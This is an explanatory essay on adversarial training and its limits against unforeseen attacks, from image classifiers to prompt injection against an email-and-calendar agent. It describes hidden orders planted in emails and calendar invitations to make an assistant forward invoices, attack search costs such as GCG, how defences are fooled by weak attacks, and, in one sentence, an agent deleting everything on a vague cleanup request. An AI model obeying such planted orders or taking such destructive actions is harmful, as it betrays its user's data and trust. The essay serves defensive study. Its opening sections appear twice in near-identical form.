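# Why adversarial training needs threats identified in advance, and where it fails against unknown attacks

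## What adversarial training is and what it requires beforehand

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers build inputs that make the model fail, pair each one with the behaviour they wanted instead, and train the model on the pairs. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and later applied it to language models and to agents, which are language models that use tools and act on someone's behalf. It can help a great deal against attacks like those in the training set, but its effect on attacks that nobody thought to include is much less certain.

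*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an assistant that handles a person's email and calendar. When the user asks it to tell regular collaborators about a vacation, it identifies them from recent meetings and emails, then writes to them. Suppose its developers worry that strangers will email the user messages with hidden orders, such as "forward the last ten invoices to this address". They write several thousand such emails, pair each with the right response (do the user's task and ignore the order), and train the model until it ignores nearly all the orders. Then a stranger sends a meeting invitation with an order hidden in the description field, and the assistant reads it while looking up last week's meetings.

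The assistant may ignore this order too if training taught it to take orders only from the user, but it may forward the invoices if it learned only to ignore orders in emails. The training data fit both lessons equally well. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated the calendar route in *Invitation Is All You Need*, where they hijacked Google's Gemini assistant with an instruction planted in an invitation.

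An indirect prompt injection is an order hidden in content that an agent reads, meant to turn the agent against its user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer forbids. An adversarial example, the older and broader term, is an input designed to make a model get it wrong, often through a change too small to notice. An assistant that reads the screen and operates the mail program with clicks and keystrokes is also a computer-using agent, a term that covers AI systems that operate a browser, phone or desktop in this way.

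The developers in the example had a threat model, whether or not they wrote it down. A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can change, how they can change it, what they want and how much effort they can put in. In this case, the attacker can put any wording in the text of incoming email, wants private documents, and has perhaps a few hundred tries and no access to the model's weights. The attack space is the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. The calendar invitation is outside that space, so it is an unforeseen attack, meaning a kind that the defender neither specified nor trained on.

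Developers usually report how such a defence performs as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches their goal. Suppose the rate falls from 40% to 2% on the developers' test emails. That is a real gain, but they measured it only on emails, and only on those in a static attack set, a list fixed before they tested the defence. In an adaptive attack, a determined stranger would study how this assistant responds and rewrite the message until one version works. The 2% rate on the fixed list is not an upper bound on how often that would succeed.

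### The survey's claim and its support

*A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 124 papers and briefly covers adversarial training as one of fourteen kinds of defence. According to the survey, adversarial training makes models more robust without changing their architecture, but "identifying possible adversarial threats in advance would be a prerequisite."

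They cite nothing for either statement. Most of the sources in the surrounding paragraph concern the attacks, such as tiny changes to what an agent sees on the screen. For evidence that the training works, the paragraph relies on a single system called AutoSafe. The survey's table of defences and threats also lists adversarial training only against adversarial attacks, and lists other defences against prompt injection. Read strictly, the survey doesn't claim that adversarial training would help the email assistant. But Chen and colleagues define an adversarial attack as deliberate manipulation of an agent's input or environment to induce harmful behaviour, and a planted order fits that definition. The prerequisite also depends little on the type of attack. Training needs examples, which a person or program has to produce from some idea of what an attack looks like.

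*SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoSafe, a method that starts with some idea of the threats, in the form of a list of toolkits an agent might use and a list of ten kinds of harm, such as privacy leaks and financial losses. A language model wrote user requests that could lead to one of those harms if the agent used the tools carelessly. Another model simulated the tools' responses while an agent worked on the request, until a model acting as judge flagged an unsafe action. The agent then received criticism and revised the action until the judge accepted it or the attempts ran out. The researchers then fine-tuned existing open-weight models on the accepted actions.

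Before training, the four models Zhou and colleagues tested acted safely in 20% to 36% of 50 scenarios built from an earlier benchmark called ToolEmu. Afterwards they did so in 58% to 78%. With only 50 scenarios the exact percentages are rough, but a gain of about 40 points is far too large to be noise. The researchers also used their own scenario-generating method to make the test scenarios, so the figures measure safety in new situations much more than safety against new kinds of harm. Some of the scenarios involve no attacker, such as one where a user vaguely asks the agent to clean up the system and it deletes everything. The researchers built the AutoSafe dataset before fine-tuning, so anything the generator missed stayed out of the training data. The survey instead describes AutoSafe as supplying adversarial examples "on-the-fly" during fine-tuning.

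### From image classifiers to agents

How much a developer must know in advance has changed over the method's history, and so has the form which that knowledge takes.

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier assign a wrong label of their choice. For every network they studied, they found changes that a person would hardly see. In one set of pictures, a well-known classifier labelled every altered image an ostrich. Many altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the problem was not specific to one model. Szegedy and colleagues then added a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples to the training data of a small network for handwritten digits.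 Its error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with a standard penalty on large weights. They were trying to improve accuracy on ordinary images, with little attention to defence. The gain appeared only when they generated adversarial examples for the outputs of the network's internal layers, which is close to what researchers now call latent adversarial training.

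The search was too slow to be practical until Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a faster method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions. In a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, shifting every input by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the output by $\varepsilon m n$. No pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, but an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so the changes add up. For a real network, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates the gradient (how the model's error responds to each pixel) once to find which way to shift each pixel.

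FGSM takes so little compute that Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples against the current network throughout training. This reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size, and those networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the FGSM examples. The protection therefore came from training on changes chosen to cause errors, since training on random changes had almost no effect.

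Three years later, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) restated training as a worst-case, or min-max, problem, in which the goal is to find the model with the lowest error under the most damaging change the attacker may make. They first defined the attacks that the model should resist by giving each image a perturbation set, which contains every altered version the attacker may submit. In their experiments, the set held every version in which no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. During training they searched this set with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps where FGSM takes one. The resulting digit classifier had a robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack, of 89% against the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs,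 robust accuracy was 46%, compared with 87% accuracy on unaltered images.

Their experiments also qualify the survey's remark about architecture. Although adversarial training adds no new component to a model, it may well need a larger model. Small networks that they trained against PGD gave every image the same label, and for CIFAR-10 they made the network's layers ten times wider. Goodfellow and colleagues had likewise gone from 240 to 1,600 units per layer.

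Describing the attacks well is not enough if the search through them is weak. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large $\varepsilon$ had no robustness to PGD, although both attacks stay within the same perturbation set. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that FGSM-trained models resisted attackers who could compute the model's gradients better than attackers who could not. Training had made the gradients misleading but left the weaknesses in place. Wong and Rice (2020) later showed in *Fast is better than free* that one-step attacks like FGSM can work for training, though they had seemed useless. If FGSM starts from a random point near the image, training on it works as well as training on PGD, and they reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in six minutes. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed because of what they called catastrophic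 overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to stronger attacks during training.

*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) argues that an attack on a language model produces bad text, while an attack on an agent can lead to destructive action. It recommends adversarial training among other "traditional techniques", and it adopts the notation of image research, which writes an attack as the original input plus a perturbation. This notation suits images, but an email that orders the assistant to forward invoices is not a slightly altered version of a harmless email, so the developer has no perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ to set. Zhou and colleagues had to define their attack space with lists of tools and harms instead.

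### What "identify" can mean

Chen and colleagues don't say what "identifying" a threat involves. Depending on the answer, their survey's prerequisite could be a severe limitation, a mild one or a mistake.

Adversarial training can protect a network against attacks that were not in its training set, so identifying a threat in advance doesn't require knowing the exact altered image or the exact wording of an email. If it stopped only the attacks it had trained on, a blocklist could do the same job. Goodfellow and colleagues measured 17.9% error on FGSM examples made from test images that the network had never trained on. The error was nearly the same, 19.6%, when they generated the attacks against a different network.

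More plausibly, the developer must know a family of attacks and describe it well enough for an algorithm to search it. Mądry and colleagues require this, and they contrast it with defending against specific known attacks. The developer need not foresee any particular member of the family, since the algorithm searches for the harmful ones. For the email assistant, the family might be "any order, in any wording, in the body of an email". On this reading the survey's claim is correct and substantive, because the guarantee covers only the family. Actual robustness does not match the guarantee exactly. The digit classifier, trained with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, lost accuracy sharply once attackers could go slightly beyond that value. Yet it kept much of its resistance when Mądry and colleagues limited the overall size of the change, a measure they had not used in training, instead of the change to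 any one pixel.

Under the least demanding interpretation, the developer needs to know only the attacker's goal and point of entry. For example, the developer knows that somebody will try to extract documents through content the assistant reads, and uses a generator to invent the attempts. AutoSafe comes close to this, with tools and harms fixed in advance and scenarios left open. I think this is still a substantial prerequisite, even though any developer can list the tools they gave the agent and the outcomes they fear, because such a list can easily be incomplete.

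## What adversarial training is and what it requires beforehand

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers build inputs that make the model fail, pair each one with the behaviour they wanted instead, and train the model on the pairs. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and later applied it to language models and to agents, which are language models that use tools and act on someone's behalf. It can help a great deal against attacks like those in the training set, but its effect on attacks that nobody thought to include is much less certain.

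*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an assistant that handles a person's email and calendar. When the user asks it to tell regular collaborators about a vacation, it works out who they are from recent meetings and emails, then writes to them. Suppose its developers worry that strangers will email the user and hide an order in the message, such as "forward the last ten invoices to this address". They write several thousand such emails, pair each with the right response, which is to do the user's task and ignore the order, and train the model until it ignores nearly all the hidden orders. Then a stranger sends a meeting invitation with an order in the description field, and the assistant comes across it while looking up last week's meetings.

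The assistant may ignore this order too if training taught it to take orders only from the user, but it may forward the invoices if it learned only to ignore orders in emails. The training data are equally consistent with both lessons. *Invitation Is All You Need* describes a real calendar attack, in which Nassi, Cohen and Yair hijacked Google's Gemini assistant with an instruction planted in an invitation.

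An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content that an agent reads, meant to turn the agent against its user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer forbids. "Adversarial example" is an older and broader term for an input designed to make a model get it wrong, often through a change too small to notice. If the assistant reads the screen and operates the mail program with clicks and keystrokes, it is also a computer-using agent, the name for AI systems that operate a browser, phone or desktop this way.

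The developers in the example had a threat model, whether or not they wrote it down. A threat model describes what the attacker can control, which changes they may make, what they want and how much effort they can spend. Here the attacker can put any wording in incoming email, wants private documents, and has perhaps a few hundred tries and no access to the model's weights. The attack space is the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. The calendar invitation lies outside that space, so it is an unforeseen attack, meaning one of a kind that the defender neither trained on nor specified.

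Developers usually report how well such a defence performs as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches their goal. Suppose the rate falls from 40% to 2% on the developers' test emails. That is a real gain, but it was measured only on those emails, which form a static attack set, a list the developers fixed before they tested the defence. A determined attacker could use an adaptive attack, studying how this assistant responds and rewriting the message until one version works. Such an attack could succeed more than 2% of the time.

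### The survey's claim and its support

*A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 124 papers and briefly covers adversarial training as one of fourteen kinds of defence. According to the survey, adversarial training makes models more robust without changing their architecture, but "identifying possible adversarial threats in advance would be a prerequisite."

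Chen and colleagues cite nothing for either statement. The surrounding paragraph cites another survey and two papers on attacks through what an agent sees on the screen. Its only evidence that the training works is a single system called AutoSafe. The survey's table of defences and threats lists adversarial training against adversarial attacks only, and lists other defences against prompt injection. Read strictly, then, the survey does not claim that adversarial training would help the email assistant. But Chen and colleagues define an adversarial attack as deliberate manipulation of an agent's input or environment to induce harmful behaviour, and a planted order fits that definition. The prerequisite also depends little on the type of attack, because training needs examples, and the person or program producing them has to start from an idea of what an attack looks like.

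AutoSafe, the method in *SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows how loosely threats can be defined beforehand. The researchers began with a list of toolkits an agent might use and a list of ten kinds of harm, such as privacy leaks and financial losses. A language model wrote user requests for which careless use of the tools could cause one of those harms. Another simulated the tools' responses while an agent worked on the request, until a model acting as judge flagged an unsafe action. The agent then received criticism and revised the action until the judge accepted it or the attempts ran out. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned existing open-weight models on the accepted actions.

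Before training, the four models Zhou and colleagues tested acted safely in 20% to 36% of the 50 scenarios built from an earlier benchmark called ToolEmu. After training, they did so in 58% to 78%. The exact percentages are rough with only 50 scenarios, but a gain of about 40 points is far too large to be noise. The researchers generated the test scenarios with the same method they used for the training scenarios, so the figures measure how the models handle new situations much more than new kinds of harm. Some of the risks they target also involve no attacker, such as an agent deleting everything when a user vaguely asks it to clean up the system. They built the dataset before fine-tuning began, although the survey describes AutoSafe as supplying adversarial examples "on-the-fly" during fine-tuning. The training therefore left out anything the generator had missed.

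### From image classifiers to agents

How much a developer must know in advance has changed over the method's history, and so has the form which that knowledge takes.

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a wrong label of their choice. For every network they studied, they could find changes that were barely visible to a person. In one set of pictures, a well-known classifier labelled every altered image an ostrich. Many altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the problem was not specific to one model. Szegedy and colleagues then mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training of a small network for handwritten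 digits, mainly to improve its accuracy on ordinary images. Its error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with only a standard penalty on large weights. The gain appeared only when they generated adversarial examples for the outputs of the network's internal layers, which is close to what researchers now call latent adversarial training.

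The slow search made the method impractical until Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published a shortcut in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions. In a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, shifting every input by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$. Each pixel changes by only $\varepsilon$, but an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so the effects add up. For a real network, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds which way to shift each pixel by calculating the gradient (how the model's error responds to each pixel) just once.

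FGSM takes little compute, so Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples against the current state of the network throughout training. This reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size, and those networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the FGSM examples. The protection therefore came almost entirely from training on changes that an algorithm had chosen to cause errors, rather than from exposure to altered images in general.

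In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) framed training as a min-max problem, in which the goal is to find the model with the lowest error under the most damaging change the attacker may make. They first define the attacks the model should resist by fixing a perturbation set for each image, which contains every altered version the attacker may submit. In their experiments, the set contained every version in which no pixel changed by more than $\varepsilon$. During training they searched this set with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps where FGSM takes one. The resulting digit classifier had a robust accuracy (the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack) of 89% against the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, robust accuracy was 46%, compared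 with 87% accuracy on unaltered images.

Their experiments also qualify the survey's remark about architecture. Adversarial training adds no new component to a model, but it may well require a bigger model. Small networks that they trained against PGD gave every image the same label, and for CIFAR-10 they made the network's layers ten times wider. Goodfellow and colleagues had likewise increased their network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer.

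Adversarial training can fail even when the attacks are well described, if the search through them is weak. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large $\varepsilon$ had no robustness to PGD, although both attacks stay within the same perturbation set. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that FGSM-trained models resisted attackers who could compute the model's gradients better than they resisted attackers who could not. Training had made the gradients misleading without removing the weaknesses. Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that one-step attacks can still be useful for training, contrary to what earlier results had suggested. If FGSM starts from a random point near the image, training on it works as well as training on PGD, and they reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in six minutes. They suspected that earlier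 attempts had failed because of what they called catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of resistance to stronger attacks during training.

*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) recommends adversarial training, among other "traditional techniques", for defending agents. It argues that an attack on a language model ends in bad text, while an attack on an agent can end in destructive action. It borrows its notation from work on images, where an attack is the original input plus a perturbation. This notation suits photographs, but an email that orders the assistant to forward invoices is not a slightly altered version of a harmless email, and the developer has no $\varepsilon$ to set. Zhou and colleagues had to define their attack space with lists of tools and harms instead.

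### What "identify" can mean

How strong the survey's claim is depends on what "identifying" a threat involves, and Chen and colleagues leave that open.

Unlike a blocklist, adversarial training can stop attacks that were not in its training set, so identifying a threat in advance doesn't require knowing the exact altered image or the exact wording of an email. Goodfellow and colleagues measured 17.9% error for an adversarially trained network on FGSM examples made from test images it had never trained on. When they generated the attacks against a different network, the error was 19.6%.

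More plausibly, the developer must know a family of attacks and describe it well enough for an algorithm to search it. Mądry and colleagues require this, and contrast it with defending against specific known attacks. The developer need not foresee any particular member of the family, because the algorithm searches for the harmful ones. For the email assistant, the family might be "any order, in any wording, in the body of an email". On this reading the survey's claim is correct and substantive, because any guarantee from the training covers only that family. Actual robustness doesn't match the family's boundaries exactly. The digit classifier, trained with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, lost accuracy sharply once attackers could slightly exceed that value. Yet it kept a good deal of its resistance when Mądry and colleagues limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to any one pixel,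 even though its training had not used that limit.

On the least demanding interpretation, the developer needs to know only the attacker's goal and point of entry. For example, the developer knows that somebody will try to extract documents through content the assistant reads, and has a generator invent the attempts. AutoSafe comes close to this, since it fixes the tools and harms in advance but leaves the scenarios open. Any developer can list the tools they gave the agent and the outcomes they want to prevent, but it is easy to leave something out. The developers of the email assistant had built it to read the calendar, yet they listed email as the only point of entry.

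A developer who knows less about the threats beforehand can also guarantee less afterwards. If a model withstands the worst change in a perturbation set, it withstands every change in the set, and the remaining doubt is whether the search found the worst one. Sampling scenarios from a generator doesn't support the same inference, because nobody has defined the full set of scenarios it could produce. An attacker with a familiar goal and a familiar means of access can still use a scenario that the generator never produced.

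## Where the expected attacks enter the training procedure

In the version of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues set out, nearly everything the developer assumes about attackers enters through the perturbation set. The method looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an original input, such as a photograph, and $y$ is its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that such pairs come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution, which developers estimate by averaging over their training set. The model is $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. $S(x)$ is the perturbation set of $x$, and $x'$ is any altered version of $x$ in that set. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's output is. A common choice is the negative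 logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

For one photograph, the formula's inner maximum corresponds to the most damaging allowed alteration, which is what an attacker wants to find. The average extends this to all photographs, and the outer minimum is the training. If $S(x)$ contained only $x$, no alterations would be allowed and the formula would describe ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about them from 1939.

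Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes the ideal attack, the true worst case in the set, from the attack procedure, an algorithm that searches for it. The developer has to supply both.

### One training step

The usual procedure is PGD, which searches in many small steps. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues allowed each value to change by at most $\varepsilon = 8$ and searched with seven steps of size 2.

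Take a single pixel value of 120, which the attacker may move anywhere between 112 and 128. The search starts at a random point in the set, so suppose this value starts at 125. The algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Only the sign of each gradient matters, and it gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. If the sign is positive, 125 becomes 127. If it is positive again, 127 becomes 129, which is outside the allowed range, so the algorithm sets the value back to 128. This correction is the projection. In symbols, one step is

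$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L\big(f_\theta(x^{t}),y\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{S(x)}$ moves any point that has left the set to the nearest point inside it.

After seven steps the algorithm has an altered photograph $x'$, and only now do the weights change:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big),$$

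where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. In practice developers do this for a batch of photographs at once. The next time the same photograph comes up, the weights are different, so the search starts again from a new random point.

This update may not make progress on the min-max problem, because it treats $x'$ as fixed even though the worst alteration depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies doing this when the loss is smooth and $x'$ is the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network, because its function has kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues could only point to their experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

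They also checked whether PGD was missing much worse alterations. For each of five images, they ran the search from 100,000 random starting points. The searches ended at points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated worse points might exist. Longer searches did find somewhat worse alterations. The CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy fell from 50% against attacks of seven steps to 46% against attacks of twenty. The digit classifier's fell from 93% with 40 steps and one start to 89% with 100 steps and twenty starts.

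The search makes training slow. With seven attack steps, each weight update requires eight gradient computations instead of the one in ordinary training. Wong and Rice report that the original adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took about 80 hours, though general techniques for fast training let them train against a seven-step attack in 69 minutes.

### What the developer fixes before the first step

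Before adversarial training can begin, the developer must settle five things: where the attack enters, which changes the attacker may make, what the attacker wants, how much effort goes into searching for attacks, and what counts as a failure. These choices are so standard for image classifiers that they are easy to overlook, but each takes some work for agents. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) set out their choices for tests of Google's Gemini models. They then used the test results in training a later version.

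| Choice | Image classifier (Mądry and colleagues) | Tool-using agent (Shi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Point of entry | The pixels of the image | Data the agent retrieves, such as an email, but not the user's request |
| Allowed changes | At most 8 out of 255 per pixel value | Text that the attacker plants in that data |
| Attacker's goal | Any wrong label | A function call that sends private data to the attacker |
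| Search budget | Seven gradient steps, with full access to the weights | Repeated attempts on invented conversations, with access to the model's outputs and sometimes their probabilities |
| Test of failure | High loss on the correct label | An automatic check for the attacker's function call in the correct format |

A developer cannot include every possible change in $S(x)$ as a precaution, because training pairs each $x'$ with the original label $y$, which must still be the right answer. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then recover the label. Mądry and colleagues noticed that an earlier paper had nonetheless reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$. Its researchers had tested only against FGSM, which had not found the grey image.

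The email assistant's set of attacks also needs a boundary, though a different one. The set can include a stranger's orders in any wording, however long or clever, because they don't change what the assistant should do. But users sometimes ask the assistant to do what a colleague's email says. If the developer includes those emails too, training will teach the assistant to disobey its user.

Shi and colleagues also give the attacker a different goal from the one in the image formula. They assume that the attacker doesn't know the victim's private data, and so has to write one text that works on average over many possible users and secrets. In the image formula, the maximum is inside the average, so the attacker tailors a new alteration to every photograph. An attacker who can tailor the attack does at least as well as one who must use the same text for everybody. Resistance to injections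 written for many users is therefore weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker who knows the victim.

The search for adversarial examples during training usually runs far fewer steps than a real attacker could. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a threat model shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computing power, for example to fewer than several thousand attack steps, and they used up to 10,000. Running that many steps on every image in every pass through the data would make training impractically slow. Seven steps can be enough for images because the loss that PGD reaches levels off quickly, but a developer has to check whether the same is true of any other kind of attack.

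Checking whether an attack worked is trivial for a classifier but error-prone for an agent. The check in Shi and colleagues' threat model returns 1 if the model's output contains a specific function call, correctly formatted, and 0 otherwise. An agent that leaked the same invoices through a different function would score 0, even though the attack worked. Some developers use a language model as the judge instead, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that an attack can fool the judge as well as the model under test. They verified their own successful attacks by hand.

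Dai and colleagues express this as a game. The defender picks a training method using knowledge of an attack space $T$, and the attacker, who may know the method, then picks a procedure for searching $T$. The game restricts both players to the same $T$, but a real attacker is not limited to it.

### Why the architecture can stay the same

The weight update above differs from ordinary training only in using $x'$ instead of $x$. The network keeps the same layers and connections, and it runs the same way after deployment, so Chen and colleagues remark that robustness improves without architectural changes. Everything the network learns about attacks comes from the training examples and the loss on them. Developers can therefore apply the method to almost any model they can train.

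Other defences build the protection into the model's structure. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys both these defences and adversarial training for agents that learn by trial and error. One option is a recurrent network, which chooses each action from a sequence of observations. If an attacker corrupts a single observation, the others limit the damage. That benefit comes partly from the design, and the developer doesn't need a corrupted example to get it.

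The drawback of learning only from examples follows from the formula. Suppose that two settings of the weights, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, produce identical outputs for every altered input in every perturbation set, but that $\theta_B$ fails on some attack outside those sets. The two settings have the same loss, because the outside attack doesn't appear in the formula. For the email assistant, $\theta_A$ could be a setting that ignores strangers' orders everywhere, and $\theta_B$ one that ignores them only in emails. If training arrives at $\theta_B$ and the loss there is already minimal, no gradient moves the weights towards $\theta_A$.

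The attack in the calendar invitation may still fail. The model shares weights across inputs, so an update that changes its response to an email also changes its response to an invitation, possibly for the better. But the developer hasn't trained for this generalisation or measured it. It depends on how similarly the model represents the two attacks, what the model had learned earlier, and which of many equally good solutions the training happens to reach.

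Collecting more data lets training cover more threats, but not all of them. *BraveGuard* (2026) describes a system that collects reports of threats from public sources, turns them into tasks for a computer-using agent, and records what the agent does. Its developers use the recordings to train guard models, separate models that judge whether an agent's behaviour is unsafe. Average accuracy on one benchmark rose from 39% to 82%. However, threats that are missing from public sources or difficult to stage "may remain underrepresented", according to the paper.

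### Attacks computed once and attacks recomputed

The worst alteration for a photograph depends on the model's current weights, so attacks computed once and stored become outdated during training, although reusing them would save most of the computation. After a few passes, the model classifies the stored alterations correctly but misclassifies a different point in the same $S(x)$. The loss on the stored attacks falls towards zero, while the maximum in the formula may hardly have changed.

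Athalye and colleagues examined cascade adversarial training, a defence that worked partly this way. It added multi-step attacks computed against one network to the training data of a second. The attacks computed against the second network itself during training were only single-step, which take less computation. The second network's accuracy under a strong attack was 16%, whereas training with PGD attacks recomputed throughout gave over 70% for the same limit on pixel changes.

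Recomputing the attacks doesn't help if the attack is weak, because the model can learn to defeat it without becoming robust. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how this happens with single-step attacks, which rely on the loss changing in roughly a straight line near the photograph. Training can reach a very low loss on the resulting examples either by making the model robust or by bending the loss surface sharply around each photograph. In the second case, the gradient at the photograph points in a useless direction, so the attack produces harmless alterations.

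They found the second solution in a network that an earlier team had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Single-step training had cut its error under a single-step attack from 69.6% to 26.6%, close to its 22% error on unaltered photographs. When Tramèr and colleagues put a small random step before the gradient step, to get away from the bent region, the error rose to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps caused only 58.3% error, so a random first step away from the photograph worked better than one that followed the network's gradient. Alterations computed against this network were also less effective against other networks, including undefended ones, because training had weakened the attack it was supposed to prepare the network for.

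Wong and Rice described a more extreme case, called catastrophic overfitting. Without their remedy of random starting points, an FGSM-trained network classified 85% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0.00% of images under PGD attack. Even with random starts, doubling the single step from $\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$ caused the collapse again. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the remedy also stops working at larger values of $\varepsilon$. Wong and Rice had suggested that random starts help by making the training attacks more varied. The later paper argues that they help by shortening the average alteration, which keeps the attack in the region where the straight-line assumption is still fairly accurate. Researchers have since proposed several other fixes, but according to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), these don't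 adequately explain why the collapse happens.

Tramèr and colleagues had tried to solve the problem by alternating during training between attacks on the current network and attacks on other networks whose weights never changed. The network in training could not weaken the attacks made on those other networks, and the method did help against attackers who couldn't see inside the network. Against such attackers, its highest error rate fell from 41% to about 34%, and a larger network trained in the same way won the first round of a 2017 competition with 70 entries. The random-step attack still worked about as well as before for an attacker with access to the weights, so the protection was roughly limited to the kind of attacker represented in training, one who works from a different network.

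Athalye and colleagues showed that misleading gradients were common among defences. They examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning that their design left attackers without a useful gradient to follow. New attacks that worked around this defeated six of them completely and the seventh partly. PGD training, one of the two defences that held up, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

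One of the seven, thermometer encoding, shows that even a multi-step attack recomputed throughout training can be too weak. The encoding turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, which leaves no ordinary gradient. Its inventors therefore designed a seven-step attack for it, trained against that attack, and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding as designed but computed gradients through a smooth approximation of it. Accuracy dropped to 30%, well below that of PGD training without the encoding.

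They also listed warning signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason, such as a single-step attack beating a multi-step one, or an attacker without access to the weights beating one with access. The ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues studied showed the second sign. It had a 36% error rate on alterations borrowed from an undefended network, compared with 27% on those computed from its own gradients.

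These are old results about image classifiers, and most of the specific defences are now of historical interest. The choice between stored and recomputed attacks has come up again with language models, where Nasr and colleagues broke defences trained on fixed attacks and drew the same conclusion. In their view, only training that optimises attacks inside the training loop gives meaningful robustness, and only against the attacks it searches.

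That is much harder with text. A word can't be shifted by two units out of 255 as a pixel can, so PGD doesn't carry over directly. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG, a well-known gradient-based attack on language models, takes 500 steps with 512 queries to the model at each step, or 256,000 queries for a single suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). By comparison, Mądry and colleagues needed seven gradient computations for a photograph. Some developers train a second model to write the attacks, which spreads the computation over many examples. A developer without enough computing power for either method has to go back to a stored list.

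## Why robustness to one attack may not carry over to another

Attacks differ in which input features they can corrupt, so a model's robustness to an attack outside its perturbation set depends on which features it relies on. A constructed example with a linear classifier shows this with numbers small enough to check by hand.

### A constructed example

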